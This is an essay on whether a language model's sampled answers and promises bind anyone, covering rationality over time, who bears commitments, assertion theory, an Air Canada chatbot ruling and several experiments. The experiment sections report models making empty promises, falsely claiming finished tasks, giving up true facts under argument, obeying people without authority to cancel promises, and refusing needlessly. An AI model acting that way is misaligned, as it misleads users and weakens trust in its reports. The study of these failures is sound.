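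The usual objection is that people who ignore their past selves can be exploited. Someone may think that learning a certain fact should make her 75% confident of something, but be only 65% confident once she learns it. Hedden describes bets, offered before and after she learns the fact, that would each look fair to her at the time but together cost her about $5 whatever happened. He replies that two people can also act sensibly and end up with a result they both dislike, as in the prisoner's dilemma. We don't conclude that one of them must have been irrational, and he thinks the same applies to one person at two times. This won't persuade anyone who thinks a person is more closely tied to her past self than to a stranger, but the objection assumes such a tie without arguing for it.

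Another objection, from Abelard Podgorski, is that reasoning takes time, so some rules of rationality must govern processes and not just moments. Hedden allows in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that such rules may exist, but argues that they would derive from rules about single moments.

If Hedden is right, it is puzzling that reversals look so foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, gives the example of paying a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and another nickel to swap back. He proposes that this looks foolish because we are social creatures who want to tell flattering but plausible stories about ourselves. A good teammate has stable preferences, because fickle people are hard to predict.

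Doody supports this with two imagined game shows. In the first, box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher in box B, expecting to prefer the beach, then change your mind and take box A without the voucher. In the second, you don't know which holiday is in which box. You put the voucher in the box that probably holds the holiday you want, then learn that the holiday is in the other box and take that one. You lose the voucher both times, but only the first loss looks irrational. Doody's explanation is that in the first show you could have hidden your change of preference by taking box B. If he is right, part of what seems to be a duty to one's past self comes from what other people need from us.

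The dispute matters less for "Marta" than it may seem. When you choose between the boxes, the $50 in box B is a reason to take that box, whatever you think of your past self. Likewise, the chapters already in the transcript that use "Marta" are a reason to keep the name, even for a different model that took over the story and had never sampled it. So Hedden can deny that the original draw has any authority and still say that the next chapter should be about Marta.

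### Sticking to a claim of fact

Hedden allows that a person's past beliefs can be evidence, as another person's beliefs can. He notes that if Bob believes something only because Alice told him, hearing it from Bob adds little to hearing it from Alice. Likewise, if the model repeats its "no" about the bridge only because it said "no" before, the second answer adds little to the first.

It may still make sense to stick to a factual belief. Townsend's *Staying true with the help of others* describes Suzie, a student who has learned that a run of reds at roulette doesn't make black more likely. In a noisy casino her conviction fades, and she loses her savings betting on black. She would have done better to keep the belief she had worked out in class.

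Telling other people what she believes might have helped. Philip Pettit argues that someone who avows a belief stakes her reputation on keeping it. Townsend points out that the risk to her reputation has no bearing on whether the belief is true, so by strict standards it is the wrong kind of reason for believing it. He still defends the practice, because a person who avows a belief also has to answer when others ask why she holds it, and giving it up in response to a justified challenge may even improve her reputation. She therefore has reason to maintain it "only as long as the belief proves to be defensible".

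Suzie has a case for keeping her belief because she had good grounds when she formed it and because the lights and music that shook it were not evidence. Neither reason applies to a "no" sampled against the model's own leaning. The model lacked good grounds for that answer, and the toll record that challenges it is evidence.

A model could be in Suzie's position, though. Suppose it has read the toll record and answered "yes", and the user replies "Are you sure?" three times without giving a reason. The model should keep its answer, unlike Gemma 3, which often abandoned a hidden answer after advice no more accurate than a coin toss. But its reason should be the toll record, not the fact that it has already said "yes".

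### What others have built on an answer

People can rely on a factual answer as heavily as on any other. A user might rely on the model's "no" and print five hundred leaflets saying that the bridge was unfinished in 1300. Her reliance doesn't make the answer true, but it gives the model a stronger reason to tell her about the mistake before she hands them out.

If a writer has relied on a model's arbitrary choice of name for her heroine, she has a reason to keep it, and the strength of that reason depends on what a change would disrupt. After two paragraphs, she can replace "Marta" with "Ines" and lose nothing. After ten chapters, the plot may include a ring engraved with the name, and readers may already know the heroine as Marta from the first five chapters. The effort the writer has already spent is not a reason to keep the name. If one command replaces it everywhere and the plot doesn't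 depend on it, there is hardly any reason left to keep it. Even a strong reason can be outweighed, for instance if she finds out that a rival's new novel also has a heroine called Marta.

A promise can also include an arbitrary choice. Suppose a user says that any time on Friday morning will do for her reminder, and the model samples "nine" when "ten" would have been just as good. She then doesn't set her own alarm and tells a neighbour she will ring him at five past nine. If the reminder comes at ten, the fact that both times were equally good when the model sampled one would not excuse the delay. Pettit describes the attitudes people declare as "fixed points by which others can orientate", and nine o'clock has become such a point for the user.

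The model usually can't see what arrangements she has made, so it should assume that she has made some. If it turns out that no software will send the reminder, telling her a minute later does little harm, but waiting until Thursday night may be too late for the neighbour.

A promise may bind even when no one is still relying on it. The man who promised his dying friend that he would scatter her ashes still seems bound after her death, when she can no longer change her plans or suffer from his failure. Such cases don't count against the claim that reliance is enough to make a promise binding.

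The reason to stand by outputs like the name and the reminder is that other people or later work depend on them, regardless of how the outputs were produced. A writer can drop a carefully chosen name if nobody has used it yet, but she should hesitate to drop a random one that her plot depends on.

This reason does not always depend on whose output it was. The model should keep "Marta" in chapter four even if the writer thought of the name herself. But if her brother had promised the reminder, she could not blame the model when it failed to arrive.

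## Who would be bound by what a model says

If a brother promises to remind his sister of something on Friday and forgets, she knows to blame him. If the promise came from a language model, she might blame the trained model, her conversation with it, the assistant character it was playing, or the company that runs the service.

Two parallel conversations help to distinguish these candidates. On the same morning, Anna and Ben each ask the same assistant whether the bridge was complete before 1300. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 both times, but Anna gets "yes" and Ben gets "no". Two such conversations disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. If one speaker gave both answers, it has contradicted itself and, by Brandom's rules, is entitled to neither. Two speakers would only be disagreeing, as two guides might. Later Anna finds the toll record from 1295 and shows it to her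 assistant. Ben still believes the wrong answer, so somebody may owe him a correction.

### The trained model

The model is the obvious candidate because it computed both answers, but it would then be committed to both "yes" and "no". This is possible, since people occasionally tell two people opposite things, but a model would do it on almost every question about which it is unsure. Ten conversations about the bridge would all give the same answer only 0.6% of the time. Even if "yes" had a probability of 0.99, a thousand conversations would almost certainly include a "no". The model also could not take anything back, because its weights stay the same when Anna produces the toll record, and nothing changes in Ben's conversation.

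*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises the philosopher David Chalmers's reasons for rejecting the model as the thing we talk to. A model is an abstract function that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single character fits it. These reasons concern minds, and a lasting tendency to represent the bridge as complete could still belong to the model even if what it told Anna and Ben does not commit it to anything.

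The hardware is no better a candidate for the party bound by a model's statements, because a service may process one conversation in New York, then Texas, then California, and a single processor may handle Anna's and Ben's conversations at the same time.

### One conversation

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He calls them quasi-agents, meaning that they behave as if they had beliefs and desires, whether or not they do. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such an entity to an online shopping cart. Many computers around the world maintain the cart, but the shopper deals with one cart and can rely on what is in it.

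This handles the two answers neatly. Anna's conversation is committed to "yes" and Ben's to "no", so nobody has contradicted themselves.

Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts through even one conversation. He argues that the only links between one step of the calculation and the next are the transcript and the similarity of the weights, and that these are too little to make a persisting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more than the words. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token, it draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate connections to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. Like the key-value cache, these connections add no independent memory, but they show that a conversation has more internal continuity than its text suggests.

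Because those connections depend on the model, Beckmann and Butlin hold that a conversation gets a new mind if the service switches models halfway through. Chalmers holds that the same interlocutor continues as long as the new model takes over the context. Chalmers's view seems better for commitments, whoever is right about minds. If Ben's service switches models after the "no", he will still expect the new model to defend or withdraw that answer, and it has the transcript it needs to do so.

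But a conversation is poorly suited to bearing commitments. Once Ben closes the window, nothing runs on his behalf, and if he complains in a new chat, he is talking to a different bearer. Anna's toll record can't reach his conversation unless he brings it there himself. Conversations can also split. If Ben is promised a reminder and then continues the chat in two versions from that point, the one promise has two bearers.

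### The assistant character

Ben would probably complain to "Claude" or "ChatGPT", meaning a character he expects to meet again. Birch calls this character an illusion. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against treating characters as mere projections by the user. Beckmann and Butlin point to experiments in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, produced a broadly "evil" personality in unrelated conversations. Researchers have also found directions in models' activations that correspond to such personalities, so a character has some basis inside the model.

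Beckmann and Butlin use this to propose two further candidates. One is the stretch of a single conversation during which the model has a certain persona. The other combines all such stretches across every conversation with that model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) notes that both proposals require personas to be fairly distinct and stable, and that the evidence for this is preliminary.

If the character extends across conversations, it has the same problem as the model, because it told Anna "yes" and Ben "no". If it exists only within one conversation, it may disappear too easily. Suppose the assistant promises Ben a reminder, and he then asks it to talk like a medieval monk. The promise should still hold, just as an actor is still bound by his promises when he goes on stage. A character that extends across conversations could more plausibly be bound by general standards, such as admitting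 mistakes, because the assistant can meet these with both Anna and Ben even though its answers conflict.

### Whether chatbots assert anything

All this assumes that a model's answers are the kind of thing that can commit a speaker. *Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives three reasons to think that chatbots make assertions. One purpose of their outputs is arguably to inform. Chatbots also seem to do different things with words, so we object to a falsehood in an answer but not in a story. Finally, they often defend and explain what they have said, avoid contradicting it, and retract it when someone shows that it is unsupported.

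Critics object that chatbots don't understand their words, have no beliefs or intentions, don't reason about their listeners' minds, or don't stand in the right relation to the rules of assertion. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the objection about intentions furthest in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. On their view, Ben's "no" has no literal meaning, so it makes no claim that anybody could stand by.

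Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, gives a moral version. Cooperative speakers respect their listeners by taking the listeners' goals into account and acting accordingly, and anyone who receives such respect in a joint activity owes it in return. Almotahari argues that we owe language models no such respect, so they can't be giving it to us, and that without the ability to give it they cannot make assertions. The argument depends on the claim that we owe models no such respect, which someone who thinks that models do take users' goals into account might well reject.

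Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a system makes assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model trained only to predict the next word fails the first condition, because its outputs only have to be probable. Models trained further to be correct, or to keep to their sources, may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think these models fail the second.

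As Williams and Bayne describe it, sanctioning requires three things: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn defend the last requirement by imagining a thermometer with a button that users press when its reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the other two requirements, but nobody would say that it makes assertions.

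| | Do listeners track its credibility? | Is it sensitive to this? | Is losing credibility bad for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult speaker | yes | yes | yes |
| Toddler | loosely | learns from correction | not in any robust sense |
| Chatbot with further training | yes | perhaps, through training on people's ratings | no |
| Thermometer with a button | yes | yes | no |

The parallel conversations raise a further problem for chatbots. If Ben finds out that his answer was wrong, he will trust the assistant less in all his conversations, so the model or the character loses credibility. If the company then uses his complaint in training, the complaint changes a later version of the model. Neither sanction affects the conversation in which he got the wrong answer, which is the most natural bearer of the claim.

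Williams and Bayne draw a different conclusion from the same facts. They think current chatbots make proto-assertions, which have only some of the features of assertion, or have them only partly. Their other example is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day. She is not quite asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is doing more than making a noise. A thermometer doesn't make proto-assertions, because it can't defend or explain its readings and has nothing like beliefs.

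Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that assertion does not come in degrees, any more than betting does. That seems too strict, given how children learn to speak. Marsili explains the conflicting intuitions differently, suggesting that machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees. Neither proposal settles how far a proto-assertion binds the speaker. Parents correct a toddler who says "dinosaur" when she means "rhinoceros", but nobody could complain that they had relied on what she said.

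### Moore's paradox

Williams and Bayne hold that partial understanding of the rules is enough for proto-assertion. One test for it is Moore's paradox, the absurdity of asserting "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is".

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave 12 models sentences of this sort, built from 200 statements and attributed to a speaker called Robin, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models rated such sentences as more sensible than plain contradictions but less sensible than harmless sentences ending in "but that's okay", as people do. Their judgments also depended on whether Robin was asserting the first part herself. When she read "The side gate is closed" from a school worksheet and added the rest as her own comment, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points without reasoning and 53 with it. For the harmless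 sentences, the classroom setting raised acceptance by only 15 and 6 points.

Zheng and colleagues then checked whether the models got these answers by thinking about the speaker. They asked the models what Robin would say in each of twelve situations, and separately which situations could explain what she had said. In one situation, she has good evidence for a claim but doesn't believe it, like someone who has read the safety reports on a glass walkway and still expects it to give way. Many models judged that Robin would never say "It is safe, but I don't believe it" in this situation, but the same models accepted the situation as an explanation when told that she had said it. Such mismatches became more frequent with reasoning switched on. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces, which suggests they were recalling a known puzzle.

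Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, "not as a requirement on speakers". Since Robin is always the speaker, the experiment doesn't test whether models apply the requirement to themselves. Sampling could make them violate it. The model that told Ben "no" leaned towards "yes". If that leaning counts as a belief, the most accurate reply would have been the absurd "No, but I don't believe that."

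### Speakers in a game of make-believe

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, agrees with the critics that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but denies that users are deluded when they take them to mean something. He thinks users are playing a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. A banana can serve as Brutus's dagger whatever the farmer who grew it intended, and a text can likewise serve as an answer even if no one meant it.

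We can learn facts from such games. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where the town is by pretending that Italy is a boot. Mallory thinks we learn from chatbots in much the same way.

Williams and Bayne object that this view makes a chatbot just a more convincing prop than a calculator, when it also seems closer to a human speaker in substance. A second difficulty is that people may rely on the chatbot's answers. In the story, a character told Ben "no", and only that character is committed to the answer. But if Ben prints it on five hundred leaflets, he really has to pay for the printing. Similarly, people who get lost using a misprinted map may still complain to the publisher, even though the map makes no promises.

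### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no current language model can bear a commitment, so none of the candidates inside the system would do. The argument runs as follows:

1. Only an agent that can bear commitments can be morally responsible.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, which Keshet calls intrinsic intentionality, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
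3. An agent of this kind has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models have neither the thoughts nor the ability.
5. So language models cannot be morally responsible.

A thermometer illustrates what Keshet thinks a language model lacks. Its reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and when the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Sampling explains why a model can give different answers to the same question, but a random draw does not make the model the author of its answer.

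Keshet is right that the draw is not a choice, but this supports a weaker conclusion than the title suggests, because people can bind themselves to the result of a random process. The man who texted his friend "north" committed himself to that station entrance by sending the message, even if he had tossed a coin to choose it. The argument therefore depends on whether a model can do anything equivalent to sending the message, which in turn depends on the second and fourth premises.

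Part of Keshet's case for the fourth premise is out of date. He writes that developers use sampling only when running a model, never in training, and that training only teaches a model to predict text. That is true of the first stage of training. In post-training, developers commonly have a model sample its own answers and then reward the better ones. The model's outputs therefore depend on more than the statistics of text, although this doesn't give it thoughts of its own.

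In his appendix, Keshet considers the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer is a useful way to predict its behavior. Keshet replies that predicting a system as if it had beliefs doesn't make those beliefs meaningful to the system. This is a fair reply to anyone who moves straight from successful prediction to moral blame, but a weaker one to Dennett, who doesn't accept that there is a further fact about whether the beliefs are meaningful to the system.

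Keshet's reply to functionalism is less successful. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief if it has the right causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. Keshet answers that matching a person's inputs and outputs does not show that a system's states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. Williams and Bayne cite an experiment on these internal processes, in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark shifted the activations of two Llama models along one direction and made them treat false statements as true. Keshet also says that even the right internal organisation would not be enough, but that is the point in dispute, and functionalists have long rejected the arguments he takes from John Searle and Stevan Harnad.

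Keshet also points out that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, with no capacity to reconcile the two. Like the case of Anna and Ben, this counts against attributing commitments to the trained model, but if each conversation is a separate speaker, there is nothing to reconcile. Within a single conversation, a user can point out the conflict and the model can withdraw one of the statements.

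Keshet leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions. But an institution has no thoughts apart from those of its members, so it must be able to meet the second premise through people who answer for it. A chatbot's words might bind someone in the same way.

### The company behind the chatbot

Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that machines speak on behalf of people or companies. He compares them to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. When she asks for the flour, she is making her father's request. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department that endorses in advance whatever fines its AI system issues.

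Williams and Bayne think the proxy view works badly for a general chatbot, since nobody at the company has said or thought anything about the bridge. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. If the chatbot is like someone reading out another person's script, the proxy view ignores how much the chatbot itself contributes. If it is more like a spokesman who decides what to say, it must be capable of assertion after all.

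Löhr (2025) raises a different objection in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Assertions and promises create obligations to particular people, and he argues that a company often cannot hold them. He imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that learns from its owner. If she orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if Alexa tells her the sun is shining when it isn't, or fails to turn on the oven at six, she cannot reasonably blame Amazon, which sold her a working device and warned her that it would need time to learn. The chatbot seems unable to take responsibility either. Löhr concludes that we must either extend our idea of responsibility to chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers to extend it.

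Löhr's examples depend on a device that keeps changing in its owner's home. The model that answered Anna and Ben has fixed weights, and the company decided how it would sample. At temperature 0 both would have got "yes", so the company's settings made the wrong answer Ben got possible. The company could not have checked every fact about every bridge, but it had more control over chance than Amazon has over the oven in Löhr's example.

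British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal considered something close to Löhr's preferred solution in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The airline's actual policy, on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

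Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, but the decision would have been the same for a language model that sampled the answer at random or for a fixed script. The tribunal held the airline responsible because it had put the chatbot on its website and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The obligation was also to a particular customer, which is the feature that Löhr thought a company could not supply. But a small-claims tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts, and this one was based on the airline's carelessness. The tribunal did not hold that a company is committed to every sentence its chatbot produces.

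In a later American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong and the journalist had not believed the claim. The legal tests for defamation differ from those in Moffatt's case, but in both cases it mattered what the reader could reasonably take from the answer.

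A company can also cope with having told Anna "yes" and Ben "no". In Geurts's notation, the company $f$ has two commitments, where $p$ is the claim that the bridge was complete before 1300:

$$C_{f,\text{Anna}}\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{f,\text{Ben}}\,\neg p$$

The company is like a firm whose two clerks have given different answers. It can't make both answers true, but it can take responsibility to each person for what they were told. If it keeps records, it can find Ben's conversation and write to him. The trained model would have the same two commitments but no way to act on them.

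Whether it has to do so depends on what it led him to expect. If a museum put the assistant on its website to answer questions about the bridge, the museum should correct the answer once it knows of the mistake. The provider of a general assistant tells users to check important facts, so it owes Ben much less. In that case Löhr's gap is real, because if Ben never reopens the conversation, he may be left with a wrong answer that nobody has to take back.

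## Kinds of commitment that need no lasting belief

When Ben returns to his conversation after a week, the model has computed nothing for him in the meantime. Its weights are unchanged, and the service still has the transcript. If the model is still committed to anything it told him, that commitment must rest on the weights, the transcript, or something else outside the model.

Four kinds of commitment could hold without a lasting belief. On a public record, a model's statement stands until someone challenges it, and the model must then defend or openly withdraw it. Stability across samples commits a model only to what it would say again in most fresh samples. A stored promise is a database entry that lists what the model owes, to whom, and who may cancel it. Standing principles are general rules of conduct, such as admitting mistakes, that a developer trains into the model.

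### A public record

If a chat is treated as a public record of the model's commitments, the rule behind Hamblin's commitment stores and Brandom's scorekeeping applies to it. Once a user produces the toll record, the model has to defend its "no" about the bridge or take it back, whatever it believed when it answered.

*Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, examines what retracting an assertion does. A speaker who retracts an assertion is no longer responsible for its truth, and she doesn't have to say that it was false or explain why she is retracting it. A language model can therefore retract an answer without identifying what caused it.

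But a retraction doesn't erase what the speaker said or end every complaint about it. In the paper's example, a woman tells a friend that a shop will give free hats to its first customers in the morning, and he camps outside to secure a place. Late that night she calls to say she is no longer certain of the date. He can't rely on her word any more, but he may still be indignant. Ben would be in the same position as the friend if the model withdrew its "no" after he had printed his leaflets.

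A retraction also has to reach the person who heard the original statement. Someone who has promised to collect the children from school can't cancel the promise by saying to himself that he won't go. By the same standard, a model that writes "wait, that's wrong" in its hidden reasoning has not retracted what it told the user.

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models take back wrong answers that nobody has challenged. They gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City," to which one wrong answer was Hillary Clinton. They then asked the model separately where Clinton was born. They kept only the wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted, so the model had the knowledge to notice each mistake. They then put the wrong answer back into the model's turn and let the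 model continue writing.

Llama-3.1-8B did best, withdrawing 26% of its wrong answers to these questions. When given the name of a celebrity's parent and asked for the child, the three models withdrew between 1.5% and 15% of their wrong answers. They rarely withdrew a right answer.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on unrelated questions to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the models' own answers, the probe was poor at telling right from wrong but fairly good at predicting which ones the models would retract. They conclude that a model retracts an answer when it "believes" at that moment that the answer is wrong, whatever it would say if asked separately. Shifting the models' activations supported this. Shifting them towards "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all their answers, including right ones, and shifting them towards "right" almost stopped them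 retracting.

The rule requires no lasting belief, but whether a model follows it unprompted seems to depend on a momentary one. Training can change how often the model does so. On the questions about birthplaces, Llama originally withdrew about 3 right answers for every 26 wrong ones. After Yang and Jia trained it to confirm right answers and reject wrong ones, it withdrew 85 of every 100 wrong answers, but also about 24 right ones, and withdrawing a right answer leaves the user worse off.

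These were small models that did not reason before answering, and a public record requires a model to respond only when someone challenges it. But Ben has never seen the toll record, so he has no reason to challenge the answer he got. The rule helps users who already suspect a mistake, but for everyone else a wrong answer stands unless the model corrects itself.

### Stability across draws

If chance is the problem with a sampled answer, it might help to ignore the single draw and consider what the model would say in most fresh samples, taken from copies of the conversation without the earlier answer. Measuring this requires deciding when two answers count as the same. "No", "It was not" and "No, it was still unfinished in 1300" are different texts that give the same answer to the question.

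Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with a measure called semantic entropy. They sample several answers to the same question and use a language model to group those that imply each other. Then they calculate entropy, which G. and Lindsey applied to single tokens, over the groups instead of the individual texts. They use each group's share of the answers as its probability.

Suppose ten answers about the bridge are all worded differently, but six mean "yes" and four mean "no". Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30, which would suggest complete uncertainty. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a semantic entropy of 0.67. Farquhar and colleagues used high semantic entropy to detect answers that a model had made up arbitrarily, but they did not propose it as an account of commitment.

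It becomes one if we add a threshold. Suppose a model is committed to an answer only if at least eight of ten fresh samples agree on it. In the bridge case, where "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "yes" would reach the threshold 17% of the time and "no" 1% of the time, so the model would be committed to neither 82% of the time. If "yes" had a probability of 0.99, it would almost always reach the threshold.

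This removes most of the effect of chance, but a mistake that all the samples share would remain, and its semantic entropy would be zero.

A more basic difficulty is that users see only one sample. Suppose the model would say "yes" 99 times in a hundred and Ben gets the one "no". On this account, the model was never committed to "no" and has nothing to withdraw, because it would hardly ever say "no" again. Ben cannot know this because he cannot see the other samples. The account would excuse the model from correcting answers that came out wrong by chance. It therefore fails as an account of what a model owes its listeners, though it could still help a model decide how firmly to say something.

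A model can also abandon an answer during a conversation even when that answer is stable across draws. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this on five facts that should be about as secure as any, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is round. They define a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, and they expect a speaker to protect it even when she can't answer an argument against it.

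In each conversation, the user claimed the opposite of one of these facts and then tried twenty strategies, one per turn, without offering evidence about the fact itself. In some turns the user appealed to friendship, and in others the user argued that a model only repeats its training data and so can't really know anything. Sokol and colleagues ran every conversation five times on eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026.

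The October models firmly rejected the false claims at first, but all eventually gave way, typically after three to eight turns. Some of the newer models withstood the appeals to friendship but were still vulnerable to arguments about knowledge. They admitted that their confidence was only a product of training, then said the same of their confidence in the fact in question.

The test was demanding because Sokol and colleagues counted a turn as a failure if the model gave way, or even suspended judgment, in any of the five runs. They did not report how often each model failed or put people through the same conversations. Much stronger models have since appeared. Still, a sensible person might admit that she can't answer the argument and go on believing that the Earth is round, and strikingly, none of the models that gave way did this.

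The result also creates a problem for the public record. A model that withdraws "the Earth is round" because it can't refute a sceptic has followed the rule to defend a claim or give it up, so the rule needs a standard for what counts as a challenge. In Brandom's account, a challenger must offer an incompatible claim that is at least as well grounded. The toll record meets this standard, but a general doubt about whether language models know anything does not, because it would count equally against every claim the model might make.

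### A stored promise

In 1999, the computer scientist Munindar Singh described how software agents could have commitments to one another that don't depend on what any of them believes. In his account, a commitment is a relation in which a debtor owes an action to a creditor. Both belong to a context, such as an organisation, whose policies govern the commitment. The debtor can fulfil the commitment by performing the action, but only the creditor or the context can release the debtor from it.

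Ordinary promises work similarly. In an example from *Retraction and Testimonial Justification*, someone promises to go on a roller coaster with a friend, then tries to take the promise back at the front of the queue. The friend can refuse to release them from it.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, write a commitment as a list of six items:

$$c=\langle x,\,y,\,\varphi,\,\alpha,\,\rho,\,\delta\rangle$$

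For the reminder, the debtor $x$ is the assistant and the creditor $y$ is the user. The condition $\varphi$ is that it is nine o'clock on Friday, and the action $\alpha$ is to send the reminder. The term $\rho$ is the way the user can release the assistant, and $\delta$ is the period in which the reminder would still be on time. A database can store this entry until Friday.

But the entry has no effect unless some software acts on it. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the assistant's tools or the system that runs it could carry it out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the developer set up the assistant, so a program can detect an empty promise as soon as the model makes it.

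They wrote or collected 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder or a message when a task finishes. They gave these to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in five setups. One setup had no tools, and one had only basic tools such as a clock and a calculator. The other three each added one useful tool to the basic ones: a scheduler, a memory, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

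When the model had no tools and no information about when it would run, 45.9% of its replies failed. In 37.2% it made an empty promise, and in 8.7% it falsely claimed to have already done what the user wanted. In most of the others, it said openly that it couldn't do what the user wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed only 4.4% of the time, though it also judged all the replies, including its own.

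The 45.9% figure is probably too high. The judge sometimes counted a clarifying question as an empty promise, and Tang and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as low as 31.5%. In addition, more than half of the requests came from templates, and these led to more failures than requests taken from collections of voice commands and customer-support messages.

A scheduler reduced the failure rate to 14.8%, but some models still promised reminders without using it. Excluding replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, this happened with 7.6% of the promises that required the scheduler. Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies. The table shows the change in percentage points. A refusal is needless if the model could have done what it declined to do.

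| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it can remember | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Rewriting works best here, but it only makes the reply honest. The user learns that no reminder is coming and can set an alarm instead. To keep the promise, the model would have had to use the scheduler.

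Once a promise is in the database, someone may want to cancel it. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, studied this in scripted company chats. In one, Alice asks the assistant to book a room called Maple once the agenda for a meeting is final, and the assistant promises to do so. Later, someone tells it not to. Whether the promise still stands depends on whether that person has standing, which the researchers define as

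$$St(c)=\{y\}\cup\{z: y\text{ named }z\}\cup\{z:\pi\text{ lets }z\text{ release }c\}$$

Here $y$ is Alice and $\pi$ is the policy of whoever operates the assistant. Alice has standing, as does anyone she has named to decide for her and anyone the policy allows to release the promise. Her manager does not gain standing merely by outranking her.

The researchers built 1,440 such episodes and reported results for six models on 1,080 of them. Without a policy, Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69% of runs in which Alice had cancelled it, acknowledging her message and then booking the room a few turns later. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this, but it dropped the promise in 89% of runs in which a colleague who had no authority to cancel it told the model to, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 83%. When Alice cancelled and a colleague then said to go ahead, five of the six models obeyed the colleague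 in at least two thirds of runs.

Wei and colleagues found that these mistakes need different remedies. A paragraph stating who may cancel a promise mostly stopped the larger models from obeying people who had no right to cancel, but it did not stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. Giving the models a list of open promises and whom each was owed to could make this second mistake more frequent. Gemma-4-12B carried out cancelled promises in 53% of runs without the list and 74% with it, because the list still showed the cancelled promises as open. When the list also recorded the cancellations, the figure fell to 32%.

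They then let five models keep such a record themselves. Gemma now carried out only 4% of cancelled promises. But in 42% to 85% of runs without the policy, the models recorded cancellations as valid when they came from people who had no standing to cancel. With both the record and the policy, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of the scored episodes correctly, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other four models improved by 4 to 10 points, which could be due to chance.

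A stored promise therefore doesn't require the model to remember anything, but it does require an accurate record and a rule for changing it. The record covers only what someone has entered. The assistant might send the reminder on time and still leave Ben with the wrong answer about the bridge, because people don't usually store ordinary statements of fact as tasks.

### Standing principles

A developer can also train a model to follow general principles about what it has said, without any record of particular statements. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which sets out the principles OpenAI wants its models to follow, ranks the sources of instructions a model may receive. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, and developers rank above users. The model's earlier messages have "No Authority", like tool outputs and quoted text, and should not affect how the model interprets higher principles.

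OpenAI published a new version in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the ranking "fundamentally unchanged".

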